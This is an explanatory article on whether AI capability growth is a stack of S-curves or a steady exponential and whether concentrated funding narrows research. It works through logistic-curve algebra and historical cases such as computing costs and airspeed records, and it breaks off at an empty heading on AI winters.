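# Is AI progress a series of S-curves or a continuing exponential, and does concentrated capital narrow the research behind it?

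## What is the dispute about AI's growth curve and the money behind it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved at a fast and fairly regular pace since about 2019. Researchers disagree about what keeps the pace regular and how long it can last. Any single method of building AI tends to improve quickly and then level off, so long-run progress may depend on a supply of new methods. The dispute is therefore also about whether the money in AI supports the search for them. A few companies pay for the most expensive AI projects. Critics say that these companies' race to push current methods further draws money and people away from the research that produces new ones. Others reply that AI research has never had more resources for finding new methods.

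Much of the argument refers to one measurement, METR's time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times people on a large set of tasks and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a doubling time of seven months for software tasks between 2019 and 2025, while *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives four months. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and describes fast gains that are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still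 growing exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

### Exponential growth, S-curves and stacks

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at 1 and doubles every week, its doubling time is one week and it reaches 1,024 after ten weeks. Each doubling adds about as much as all the earlier growth combined, as *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out, so exponential growth looks slow for a long while and then explosive. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same number, exponential growth appears as a straight line. A quantity with a doubling time of seven months slightly more than triples each year.

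An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out exponential, is fastest at its midpoint and then flattens towards a ceiling. The midpoint is the inflection point, after which growth per unit of time starts to fall. An epidemic is the usual example, and the writer Scott Alexander uses it in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026; "sigmoid" is another word for an S-shaped curve). Early on, nearly everyone whom a patient meets can still catch the disease. Later most people have already had it, and new cases dry up. Take a town of 1,000 people with one case, where the total at first doubles every week:

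| Week | Pure doubling | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 |

The columns match to the nearest whole person for the first month. At week 6 they differ by about 6%, which noise in the case counts would easily hide. By the time the difference is obvious, the epidemic is close to its inflection point. People who have only the early part of a curve can therefore disagree in good faith about which kind it is.

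In an S-curve stack, overall progress consists of successive S-curves, each produced by a new method that takes over as the last one flattens. Alexander's example is the airspeed record, which he attributes to three or four generations of technology. Engineers improved propeller aircraft until the design reached its limits, then turned to turbojets and their successors.

A series of S-curves can produce an exponential. If each new method multiplies performance by ten before it levels off, and a new method takes over every three years, performance rises a thousandfold in nine years. On a logarithmic scale, the record has three bends but is close to a straight line overall, with a doubling time of about eleven months. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, compares the possible long-term pattern in AI to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors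 on a chip doubles about every two years.

The growth rate depends on timing as much as on the methods. If the same three methods, with the same ceilings, each take six years instead of three, the doubling time rises to about 22 months. If no fourth method turns up, growth stops at a thousand. Airspeed stopped rising at roughly 3,500 km/h, which Alexander attributes partly to money, since nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop the next technology.

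### How developers build current models

Most of today's leading systems are large language models (LLMs), which produce text by predicting what comes next. Nearly all of them use the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train a model to predict large amounts of text or other data. They then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. RL is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is much harder where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, and Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction. Developers train reasoning models, mainly by RL, to work through a problem at length before answering. These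 models added another way to improve performance, called inference scaling, which means using more computing power ("compute") each time the model runs.

Scaling means building AI with ever more compute and data. It is expensive, and only a handful of companies can do it at the largest size. The few companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Every five years, a panel of experts assesses the field for Stanford University's AI100 study. In November 2026, the panel concluded that investment in data centres and chips had overtaken earlier investment booms. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel also wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way".

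### Three positions

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that growth will continue because new methods keep arriving. He says new methods have tended to matter when an old one stopped turning extra scale into results efficiently, and that they let scaling continue from there. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* makes a common version of the same argument, that the field has already twice found something new to scale and may well do so again.

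A second position, held by Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) among others, is that growth flattens once the present methods are exhausted. Their paper, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fits an S-curve to METR's data and concludes that the inflection point has already passed. The AI100 panel gives two reasons to expect flattening: high-quality new data is running short, and the compute for frontier models costs too much. But as Constantin relates, the panel expects further gains from better algorithms, more compact models and letting models reason for longer, which is closer to predicting a new curve than a final ceiling. Ge and colleagues' own more detailed model combines two S-curves, one for base capabilities and one for reasoning, and it levels off only if no third curve follows.

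The remaining position is that growth is exponential only because spending is. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord argues that the gains are steady but come from exponentially increasing inputs, which nobody can sustain forever. His essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought) gives the arithmetic. On a test of hard school mathematics, one model's accuracy rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. For pretraining, Ord estimates that developers must double compute about 20 times, a factor of roughly a million, to halve the model's prediction error on the standard measure.

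Whitfill and colleagues turn a similar idea into a forecast. In their model, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. They use OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. On that basis, they forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues.

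*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that even if AI investment stopped rising as a share of the economy, better algorithms would still make each unit of compute about three times as effective every year, and better hardware would add a factor of 1.4. Together, these gains would increase effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years. This argument works only if algorithms keep improving at that rate when spending slows. Whitfill and colleagues assume they would not, because in their model researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also require compute. They call this assumption contestable.

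### Whether new curves arrive on time

These positions are closer than they first appear. Ord does not rule out that there may always be another method to take over, but he argues that nobody knows whether it will come in time, and that this uncertainty should lower confidence in scaling as a source of future progress. He guesses that scaling will matter about half as much as it has since 2020. The frontier labs do not claim to have every method they need either. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, quotes OpenAI's chief executive betting that someone will find a new architecture as big an improvement as the transformer was over its predecessor. Marcus takes this as a retreat, though Alexander could take it as ordinary confirmation that more curves are on the way.

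So the disagreement is really about dates. Ord said in February 2026 that he expected a slight slowdown that year and an appreciable one from 2027, so the strong results of November 2026 are so far only weak evidence against his view. They are stronger evidence against the view of Ge and colleagues, who had placed the inflection point in the past.

Alexander gives two reasons, of unequal strength, to expect another idea as big as the transformer soon. One is Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for cases where almost nothing is known, under which the expected wait is about as long as the wait so far. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for the next such idea is another nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three. Alexander thinks progress will be faster because the number of researchers has grown so much. Still, if current methods stopped producing gains in 2027,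 a nine-year gap would be plainly visible in any graph of AI progress.

His other argument matters more. If scaling stops producing gains, he expects a few months of confusion while frontier labs try out the proposals they already have, after which growth resumes at about the old rate. This prediction depends on someone having partly developed alternatives beforehand, while the existing method still worked and there was little commercial reason to look elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that frontier labs will not risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving with scale.

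### Who pays for the search

If growth needs new S-curves, it matters who funds the search for them. The crowding-out claim is the pessimistic view that work on one research path reduces the money, people or computing power available to others. A research path is a distinct approach to building AI that could start a new S-curve. A lab that falls behind its rivals this year may lose customers and investors, whereas an unusual architecture might take ten years to succeed or never succeed, so the lab has good reason to put its next researcher and its next billion dollars into the method that already works. If every lab does this, the field advances faster along the present curve but has fewer candidates ready for the next one.

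In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue from 7.2 million computer science papers that each breakthrough raised the ceiling on the number of ideas in circulation, then drew so much attention that the variety of ideas shrank. They think the next breakthrough has to come from recombining ideas that the current one has not absorbed, so a field that converges on one successful approach leaves itself less to recombine. Their evidence tracks the attention of researchers who publish, not the budgets of frontier labs, so it does not by itself show that concentrated capital causes the narrowing.

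The rival claim is that large budgets make new methods easier to find. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms improve faster when more compute goes into experiments, even if ideas get harder to find over time. On that view, the organisations with the most compute are the most likely to find the next method, and a poorer field with more varied interests would test fewer ideas. Big budgets also shorten the wait between an invention and its use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and Alexander attributes most of the delay to scaling up. A lab that committed to a new design today could give it enormous amounts of compute almost at once.

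But the model uses a single number for the quality of algorithms, so it treats a small refinement of the transformer and a replacement for it as the same kind of progress. Large budgets could well speed up refinements while doing little for replacements, in which case both camps would be partly right.

The dispute is partly about how much a larger research budget buys, which depends on how different the funded projects are from one another. If a factory owner doubles every input, output at least doubles, because the owner can do everything twice. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, observes that this isn't guaranteed in research. Two teams that do the same work produce one idea between them, and the second copy is mostly worthless because anyone can use an idea once it exists. A frontier lab that spends part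 of its billions on unlikely approaches therefore adds much more to the stock of possible successors to current methods than five labs that spend the same total on near-identical experiments and keep the results secret from each other.

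## How can methods that each level off add up to steady growth?

A few lines of algebra show why a stack of S-curves can grow exponentially and how a series of successful methods can fail to produce steady growth.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its best-known form. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) recounts his view that each individual technology follows an S-curve and levels off, while technology as a whole follows a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the last, that adds up to constant exponential growth. He treated this as a law and extended it back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang. One can ask when a cascade of S-curves produces exponential growth without accepting that extension.

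### The logistic formula

An S-curve has the formula

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−a(t − m)))

N(t) is the level at time t, K is the ceiling, and m is the midpoint, the time when the level reaches half of K. The constant e, about 2.718, is the base of natural logarithms (ln). The constant a is the growth rate at the start, when the level is far below K. During that early period, the level doubles every ln 2 / a units of time, where ln 2 is about 0.693.

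The same curve follows from a rule about how fast N grows at each moment:

dN/dt = a · N · (1 − N/K)

The left side is growth per unit of time. The bracket on the right is the share of the ceiling still unused. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1, so growth is nearly proportional to N and N rises almost exponentially. At the midpoint the bracket is one half, so the percentage growth rate is half its initial value. On a logarithmic scale, an S-curve therefore bends from the beginning, though at first too slightly to see.

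*Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model* (Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel, 1996) replaces *a* with the time the curve takes to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, which is easier to picture and equals 4.39 / *a*. The epidemic in the town of 1,000 people has a ceiling of 1,000 and an early doubling time of one week, so *a* is 0.693 per week. The epidemic reaches its midpoint just before week 10 and takes 6.3 weeks to go from 10% to 90%.

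### Adding curves together

The simplest way to build an S-curve stack is by addition. Suppose each new curve has a ceiling r times as high as the one before and reaches its midpoint T years later, while a stays the same throughout. If L(t) is the first curve, the total is

S(t) = L(t) + r·L(t − T) + r²·L(t − 2T) + …

Now move forward by T years. The second curve stands where the first one stood, but r times as high. The third stands where the second stood, again r times as high, and so on up the stack. The whole total is therefore r times what it was:

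S(t + T) ≈ r · S(t)

The relation is approximate only because the first curve has no predecessor. That curve adds at most K, which hardly matters once a few larger curves have arrived.

A quantity that multiplies by r every T years grows exponentially on average. A factor of r contains ln r / ln 2 doublings, so

doubling time = T · ln 2 / ln r

A tenfold increase contains about 3.32 doublings. With tenfold ceilings every 24 months, the doubling time is about 7.2 months. With the same ceilings every 48 months, it is about 14.4 months. A few other combinations show how the two quantities trade off:

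| Gain from each new method | New method every 12 months | Every 24 months | Every 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 14.4 months |
| 100 times | 1.8 months | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |

A hundredfold method every four years gives the same average growth as a tenfold method every two. The methods don't have to arrive at regular intervals either. Three equal gains that arrive after gaps of one, three and two years add up to the same total after six years as three that arrive two years apart, though the growth is less steady.

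The more the curves overlap, the smoother the total growth. Suppose a new curve begins every 24 months, each with a ceiling ten times higher than the last. If each curve takes 24 months to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, the total stays within about 5% of a perfect exponential. If each takes only 12 months, the total rises in steps, and its ratio to the trend is nearly twice as large at its highest as at its lowest. The average doubling time is 7.2 months in both cases. A smooth record therefore doesn't prove that a single process produced it.

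When each method's ceiling is ten times the previous one, adding the methods together gives nearly the same result as counting only the best, because all the earlier ceilings combined add only about 11% to the current one. Adding may still seem odd for a measure like the airspeed record, which is the speed of the fastest aircraft rather than a propeller aircraft's speed plus a jet's.

### When the next curve has to start

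The curves add up to steady growth only if each one's early growth rate, a, is greater than the growth rate of the overall trend, ln r / T. If a new method arrives every 24 months and each ceiling is ten times the last, each curve must at first double in less than 7.2 months. This is equivalent to climbing from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in less than about 46 months.

The trend shrinks by a factor of r for every T years we go back from a future method's midpoint. If the method shrinks more slowly than that, its share of the total grows the further back we look, until it contributes more than all the others combined. It would then have been the leading method long before the methods it was supposed to replace were.

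A successor also has to be under way while its predecessor still seems to be progressing well. In the smoother of the two examples above, the later curves already supply nearly a fifth of the total when the current curve is at its midpoint. Without them, the total would be less than half its trend level a year after that midpoint.

Theodore Modis, a forecaster who estimates that he has fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves to historical data, offers a rule of thumb for timing the handover from one curve to the next. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) puts the best time to introduce a change at the point when the new process reaches 3% of completion as the old one reaches about 90%. If the new ceiling is ten times the old one, that 3% equals 30% of the old ceiling, and the new process already accounts for about a quarter of the total. Modis derived the rule from the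 smoothest possible succession of curves, so it describes an ideal handover, and real inventions may not arrive on that schedule.

### How the line bends although every method succeeds

Suppose every new method delivers its tenfold gain, but the gaps lengthen from two years to four and then eight. The doubling time rises from 7.2 months to 14.4 and then 28.9. After 14 years performance has risen a thousandfold, whereas it would have risen ten-million-fold if the two-year gaps had continued. On a logarithmic plot the curve steadily flattens, even though each method's gain is as large as the last.

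If the gaps keep doubling, growth stops being exponential. Each gap is then two years longer than all the time before it, and the total grows roughly as a power of elapsed time, with an exponent of about 3.3. The total still has no ceiling, but it takes longer and longer to double.

Smaller gains have a similar effect. If a new method arrives every two years, but the first multiplies the total by 10, the second by 5 and the third by 2.5, the doubling time lengthens from 7.2 months to 10.3 and then 18.2. If the methods' gains add instead of multiplying, and each method brings only the same absolute improvement as the last, growth is linear and the curve flattens on a logarithmic scale.

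The exponential comes from assuming that ceilings rise by a constant factor r at a regular interval T, not from the S-curves themselves. The logistic formula determines neither value, so anyone who forecasts steady growth from a stack of S-curves must get both from elsewhere, for instance from the history of inventions or the economics of research.

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) models a company's progress in putting AI to use as a stack of three S-curves, one for older machine learning and automation, one for generative and agentic AI, and one for autonomous AI. The ceilings shrink from 4.0 to 3.5 to 2.5, and the midpoints get further apart, falling at 18, 36 and 60 on the model's time scale. The paper uses a stack because a single curve with a fixed ceiling of 10 would be too pessimistic once new capabilities appear. But the three ceilings also add up to 10, so without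 a fourth curve the stack flattens at the same level as the single curve.

Some evidence suggests that S-curves in AI research have been getting shorter. Lu and colleagues find that the number of ideas in active use follows an S-curve after each breakthrough, and that successive cycles saturate earlier. The number then tends to fall, whereas a logistic curve would stay at its ceiling. The fall was modest in the cycle that followed AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, and severe in the one that followed the transformer. For LLMs, the curve has begun to bend downwards while the expansion is still in progress, though Lu and colleagues consider the data since 2022 too thin for a definite conclusion. These counts don't measure capability, and models keep most of what their builders learned from earlier methods even after researchers stop writing about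 them. But if capability did follow the same pattern, each method would level off sooner, and new ones would have to arrive more often to prevent flat stretches.

### Multiplying curves together

Adding the curves makes sense when methods replace one another, but some methods improve the results of earlier ones. Reasoning training, for example, cannot achieve much without a strong pretrained model, and it makes a strong model considerably better. This is why Ge and colleagues multiply their curves.

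How good a new method has to be depends on whether gains add or multiply. If they add, each method must contribute ten times as much as the last in absolute terms to keep the same exponential pace. If they multiply, a method that makes any system three times better can arrive at any point and still triple performance. Equally good methods can therefore sustain exponential growth if their gains multiply, but only linear growth if they add.

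Ge and colleagues prove a result, their Theorem 3.1, about a product of k logistic curves. Each has a ceiling of 1, and their midpoints are evenly spaced at α, 2α and so on up to kα, with α at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is time and f is the fraction of the final level that the whole stack has reached. The easiest way to understand the theorem is through the log growth rate, which is the slope of the line on a logarithmic plot. When quantities multiply, their log growth rates add. The rate for a single curve is 1 − σ: it starts at 1, passes one half at the midpoint and falls to zero. For the product, then,

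log growth rate of f = k − [σ(x − α) + σ(x − 2α) + … + σ(x − kα)]

The rate starts at k and loses one unit as each curve passes through its midpoint. Take five curves, each with an early doubling time of 20 months on its own, and put their midpoints far apart:

| Midpoints passed | Curves still growing | Doubling time of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 months |
| 1 | 4 | 5 months |
| 2 | 3 | 6.7 months |
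| 3 | 2 | 10 months |
| 4 | 1 | 20 months |
| 5 | 0 | no further doubling |

The theorem puts bounds on each phase. Before time zero, f stays within a factor of five of a pure exponential with growth rate k. After the last midpoint, f lies between one quarter and 1, so at most a fourfold improvement remains, however long one waits. In between, it is roughly

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²)

Growth in this middle phase is slower than exponential because the squared term in the exponent has a minus sign. Ge and colleagues call it "squared exponential growth", which suggests the opposite, but they add that the base of the exponential decays throughout the phase. The expression traces the rising side of a bell curve, and its log growth rate, k − x/α, falls by one each time x increases by α.

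### What the theorem assumes

The final plateau follows from fixing k in advance. Growth ends after the second curve if k = 2 and after the twentieth if k = 20. The proof is sound for any k but gives no reason to prefer one value, so it isn't evidence that AI is about to flatten. Ge and colleagues write that a plateau is "baked into" their model unless a significant breakthrough occurs, and they leave it to specialists to judge whether one will. They also list multiplying the curves as a limitation that needs much more work to validate.

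Growth in such a product can also never speed up. Each curve's log growth rate only falls, so the sum of these rates falls too, and the line on a logarithmic plot bends downwards everywhere. This happens because all k methods are present from the start and growing at close to their maximum percentage rate, including those whose midpoints lie far in the future. Applied literally to AI, this would mean that reasoning training was already improving at about its maximum percentage rate in the days of GPT-2, years before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. The theorem describes a fixed stock of methods that the field gradually uses up, whereas in the rival picture people keep inventing new ones.

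The version that Ge and colleagues fit to METR's data differs in just this respect. It multiplies base capability by 1 + γ · (reasoning capability), where γ is a constant and reasoning capability counts as zero for models that lack it.

This second factor equals 1 until reasoning is introduced, so it adds nothing to growth before then. It then climbs to 1 + γ, adding to growth as it rises, and levels off. A factor like this can steepen the line on a logarithmic plot when a new method is introduced.

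If a new factor enters every T years and each eventually multiplies performance by r, the average doubling time is T · ln 2 / ln r, the same formula as for the additive stack. So as long as new methods keep arriving, the size and timing of their curves determine the average growth rate, whether their gains add or multiply.

This helps interpret a shortening of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from seven months to four, the two figures in circulation. The doubling time can't shorten if new methods keep arriving at the same rate and bringing the same gain. If a new method arrives every two years, each would have to bring a 64-fold gain, up from about 11-fold. If each method brings a tenfold gain, a new one would have to arrive every 13 months instead of every 23.

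One S-curve can also set the ceiling for another, rather than being added to it or multiplied by it. *Carrying capacity* (Meyer and Ausubel, 1999) models a single growing quantity whose ceiling rises along its own S-curve as new technologies spread. The paper applies this model to the populations of England and Japan, with one change of ceiling in each. The equivalent in AI would be an invention that gives an existing method more room to grow.

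### Splitting a record into curves

All of this starts from known curves and works out the total, but analysts usually have the total and want to find the curves. The standard method is loglet analysis, which Meyer, Yung and Ausubel set out in 1999. The name joins "logistic" and "wavelet".

The analyst first decides how many S-curves to look for. A computer then searches for the ceiling, duration and midpoint of each curve that make the sum of the curves match the record most closely. *Triple Helix synergy and patent dynamics. Cross country compartison* (2024) notes that the 1999 method examines both the series and its first differences, the changes from one observation to the next. An S-curve that is hard to spot in a running total shows up as a separate hump in these changes. Finally, the analyst can divide each curve's level by the distance left to its ceiling and plot the result on a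 logarithmic scale. This turns every S-curve into a straight line, so several fit on one graph.

Marchetti and colleagues split England's population since 1541 into two S-curves. The first has a ceiling of 5 million and a midpoint in 1540, and they attribute its limit to medieval technology. The second adds 48 million, with a midpoint in 1892, and they link it to the Industrial Revolution. They argue that animal populations often fit a single curve because their surroundings set a constant limit, whereas people keep shifting their own limit by inventing things.

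But a sum of enough S-curves can fit almost any data, because each curve adds three adjustable numbers. Ge and colleagues had data on 15 frontier models, so a sum of five S-curves would have had as many adjustable numbers as data points. There also isn't always a right number of curves to find, because a large S-curve can itself break down into a cascade of smaller ones, as Modis points out.

*Approximation of the Gompertz function with a multilogistic function* (Rządkowski, 2024) unintentionally shows that several logistic curves can closely fit data that didn't come from several processes. Rządkowski generated data from the Gompertz function, a different S-shaped curve with a single formula and no component parts, using a ceiling of 100,000. He then reproduced the data with three logistic curves, one of which has a negative ceiling and so lowers the total. The largest error is 525, and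 the curves account for 99.9985% of the variation. He suggests that in business the first curve could represent growth in favourable conditions, the second resistance from competitors, and the third a boost once that resistance fades. This interpretation is plausible, but the data came from a single equation that didn't include competitors.

A close fit therefore cannot show that the curves correspond to real methods. That requires independent evidence, such as a documented date when developers adopted a technique, followed by a burst of growth only in systems that use it.

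Even a correct decomposition covers only the curves that have already begun. Marchetti and colleagues fitted four curves to the population of the United States, but conceded that other fits were equally good and that the method does not show what comes next. To get around this, they drew one larger S-curve through the midpoints of the four, an exercise they called "acrobatic", and got a limit of around 390 million people in roughly 2100. A forecast of the next AI method from the spacing of the last two or three would have even less evidence behind it.

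## Have other technologies grown through successive S-curves?

The main method in AI has changed too few times to show how reliably new ones appear, but older technologies have longer histories. Computing kept improving through every change of hardware, while the airspeed record rose through several generations of engine and then did not rise for fifty years.

### Computing kept improving

Kurzweil made the case of computing famous. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) compared 253 devices, from early calculators to the PCs of 2006, with a person doing sums by hand. He found that the price of a calculation had fallen by a factor of about seven trillion since 1850. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern PC, so Nordhaus linked several, beginning with the time needed to add two numbers and ending with software benchmarks. The links seem sound,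 because when a colleague timed a PC on plain addition and multiplication, it was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion on the linked index.

Over this period engineers replaced the underlying hardware several times. Mechanical calculators and machines built from relays (electrically operated switches) gave way to vacuum tubes in the 1940s. Transistors entered computers between 1953 and 1956, integrated circuits followed in the 1960s, and the first microprocessor appeared in 1971. The rates of cost decline that Nordhaus estimates imply these doubling times for the amount of computing a dollar buys:

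| Period | Newer hardware of the time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | Vacuum tubes | 18 months |
| 1955–65 | Transistors | 20 months |
| 1965–75 | Integrated circuits, first microprocessor | 23 months |
| 1975–85 | Personal computers | 39 months |
| 1985–95 | Faster microprocessors | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | Faster microprocessors | 14 months |

Before the mid-1940s, gains averaged around 3% a year, about the same as in the economy as a whole, though the early data are poor. The growth rate then rose more than tenfold within a few years, so even the best-known stack of S-curves is not one steady exponential. A forecast that extended the 1940 trend would have missed almost all the later gains.

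The slow decade also fits poorly with a simple account, because the doubling time stretched to more than three years soon after the microprocessor arrived, when one might have expected it to shorten. Nordhaus could not establish the cause, and his two methods give different dates for the start of the slowdown. Progress slowed but never stopped. These figures describe overall progress, so they don't show that tubes or transistors each followed an S-curve.

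### Airspeed stopped

The speed of propeller aircraft levelled off. According to the Speed Record Club, the last piston-engined aircraft to hold the overall speed record flew at 755 km/h in April 1939. No piston aircraft beat that speed until 1969, and *Aircraft Speed Records* gives the piston record as 850 km/h in 1989, a gain of about 13% in fifty years.

A new technology can overtake an old one years before it changes the trend, which makes the switch to jets harder to see in airspeed records than the usual story suggests. The first official jet record, set in November 1945, was 976 km/h. That was an average gain of 34 km/h a year over the six and a half mostly wartime years since the last piston record, compared with an average of about 26 km/h a year up to 1955. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that the rate jumped to about 208 km/h a year between 1956,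 when the British Fairey Delta 2 set a record, and 1965. By 1956, jets had held the record for more than a decade, and engineers had spent much of that time learning to build aircraft that could fly faster than sound.

The speed record for manned aircraft has not risen since 28 July 1976, when an American SR-71 spy plane reached 3,529.56 km/h, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest speed for a manned aircraft*. That flight was only about 6% faster than the 1965 record, and the SR-71 had first flown in 1964.

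Part of the reason is that air heats up as it slows down in a jet engine's intake. At more than three times the speed of sound, it gets so hot that the engine can add little more heat without damaging itself. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, calls the last technology in the series ramjets, which compress air by their forward speed alone, but the SR-71 used turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at top speed.

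But the X-15 rocket plane had already reached 7,274 km/h in October 1967, more than twice the SR-71's record speed and almost nine years before that record. It doesn't count for the record because another aircraft carried it into the air and released it. Rocket planes had little practical use, since they burned through their fuel within minutes. Satellites took over much of the spying, and the US Air Force retired the SR-71 for good in 1998. The physics made a faster plane expensive, and no customer wanted one enough to pay for it. Lockheed Martin proposed a successor in 2013, but as of 2025 nobody had confirmed a test flight.

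Alexander suggests that a good engineer could have calculated the speed limit in advance and a good economist could have predicted the lack of buyers. That seems fair for aircraft. He thinks AI forecasters are in a different position because they know how much data centres cost but not why scaling works or whether it might stop.

Cars went through a similar sequence. In a companion study, AI Impacts (2019) found that the land speed record had been rising by about 3 km/h a year before the first jet-propelled cars and then rose by 264 km/h a year. In this case the faster growth did start with the new engine, perhaps because aircraft engineers had already done the hard development work. The record has not risen since 1997.

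### What studies of many technologies found

Richard Foster, a management consultant at McKinsey, set out the classic argument for S-curves in 1986 in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. He attributed the slow start to poor understanding of a new technology and the later flattening to its natural limits. Foster plotted performance against effort, whereas most later writers plot it against time, which can hide the flattening when spending is rising. Ord makes a similar complaint about AI scaling.

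Clayton Christensen tested the S-curve idea on disk drives in 1992. Components such as recording heads did follow S-curves, but the curves flattened at different levels in different companies. Some companies got far more out of an old component than rivals that had given up on it. Christensen concluded that engineers who expect a technology to be nearly exhausted may stop trying to improve it, and that this can cause the lack of progress they predicted. The same expectation may partly explain a limit that everyone in a field accepts.

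In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance did not typically follow a single S-curve. It stayed flat for long periods and then jumped. The performance curves of rival technologies crossed more than once in some cases and never in others.

Sood, James and colleagues (2012) later ran a larger test in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*. They tracked 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory, monitors and car batteries, covering 804 technology-years. For each technology, they recorded the best product on sale each year, judged by the quality that mattered most to buyers, such as light per watt. They then held back the latest five years of data and tested which kind of curve predicted them best.

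Their own model, in which performance stays flat and then steps up, had a median error of 0.13 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.30 for an exponential and 0.31 for a logistic curve. All three had access to further information, such as the number of competing technologies. Without it, the step model's error rose to 0.20. The logistic curve's error was 0.27 and the exponential's was 0.45, both worse than the 0.24 from forecasting no improvement for five years. But when they expressed errors as percentages and used the extra information, the step model only tied with the exponential and logistic curves.

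By these estimates, the flat stretches between improvements typically lasted 15 months for magnetic storage and nearly 20 years for incandescent light bulbs, with a median of about four and a half years across the 25 technologies. Across the whole sample, longer stretches went with somewhat smaller improvements, although optical storage improved 3.6-fold after flat stretches averaging almost 11 years.

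Some of this flatness comes from how Sood and colleagues measured progress. They counted only products on sale and assumed no change between launches, so steady progress in a laboratory would appear as a series of steps if the company launched a product every four years. These pauses also occur within a single technology, and the wait for a successor can be much longer, as the airspeed record shows.

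More recent technologies improved in larger steps with shorter waits between them, which gives some support to the expectation that AI's next method will come soon. But the data didn't include research spending. The newer technologies may have improved faster because companies spent more on them. If so, the finding is weak evidence of what happens when budgets stop growing.

### Did newcomers or established companies bring the next technology?

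Foster thought attackers had the advantage because established companies keep improving the product they know. Disk drives fit this only in part. *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (Christensen, 1993) reports that the leading manufacturers pursued new components aggressively and successfully when their main customers needed them. It also reports that they missed a series of new market segments, where newcomers did well with smaller drives that were often worse by the standards of existing buyers.

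The wider evidence doesn't favour either side. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) covers 36 technologies in seven markets. Established companies introduced potentially disruptive technologies, which start out worse than the existing product, as often as newcomers did. These technologies rarely brought established companies down.

In aviation and computing, both established companies and newcomers developed new technologies. Heinkel, a German aircraft maker, held the piston airspeed record for a few weeks in spring 1939 and flew the first jet aircraft that August. In Britain, the air force officer Frank Whittle had patented a jet engine in 1930 and spent years looking for backers. The transistor came from Bell Labs, the research arm of a telephone monopoly. Intel was three years old when it released the first commercial microprocessor.

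A company may see the next technology coming and still not switch to it. LCD monitors first beat the older cathode-ray tubes on screen resolution in 1996. The tubes regained the lead for a few years, then lost it for good in 2001. According to Sood and colleagues, Sony kept investing in tubes throughout, while Samsung backed LCDs and became the world's largest maker of them. The tubes' recovery could easily have looked to Sony like proof that the older technology still had plenty of room to improve.

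The 2012 study found that as the number of competing technologies in a market rose, each one improved in smaller steps and after longer waits. This is evidence against the idea that more research paths are always better. Sood and colleagues had considered the possibility that rivalry would instead speed up every technology. They take the result as support for the view that money, researchers and laboratories are limited in the short run and have to be spread across more technologies as the number grows.

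Here variety slows the individual paths, which is the reverse of crowding out. That doesn't mean concentration is better for the field as a whole. Buyers care about the best technology available, and a market with five slow candidates may still have a successor ready when the leader stalls. The study measured the speed of each candidate but not the benefit of having alternatives.

### Did AI winters interrupt progress?

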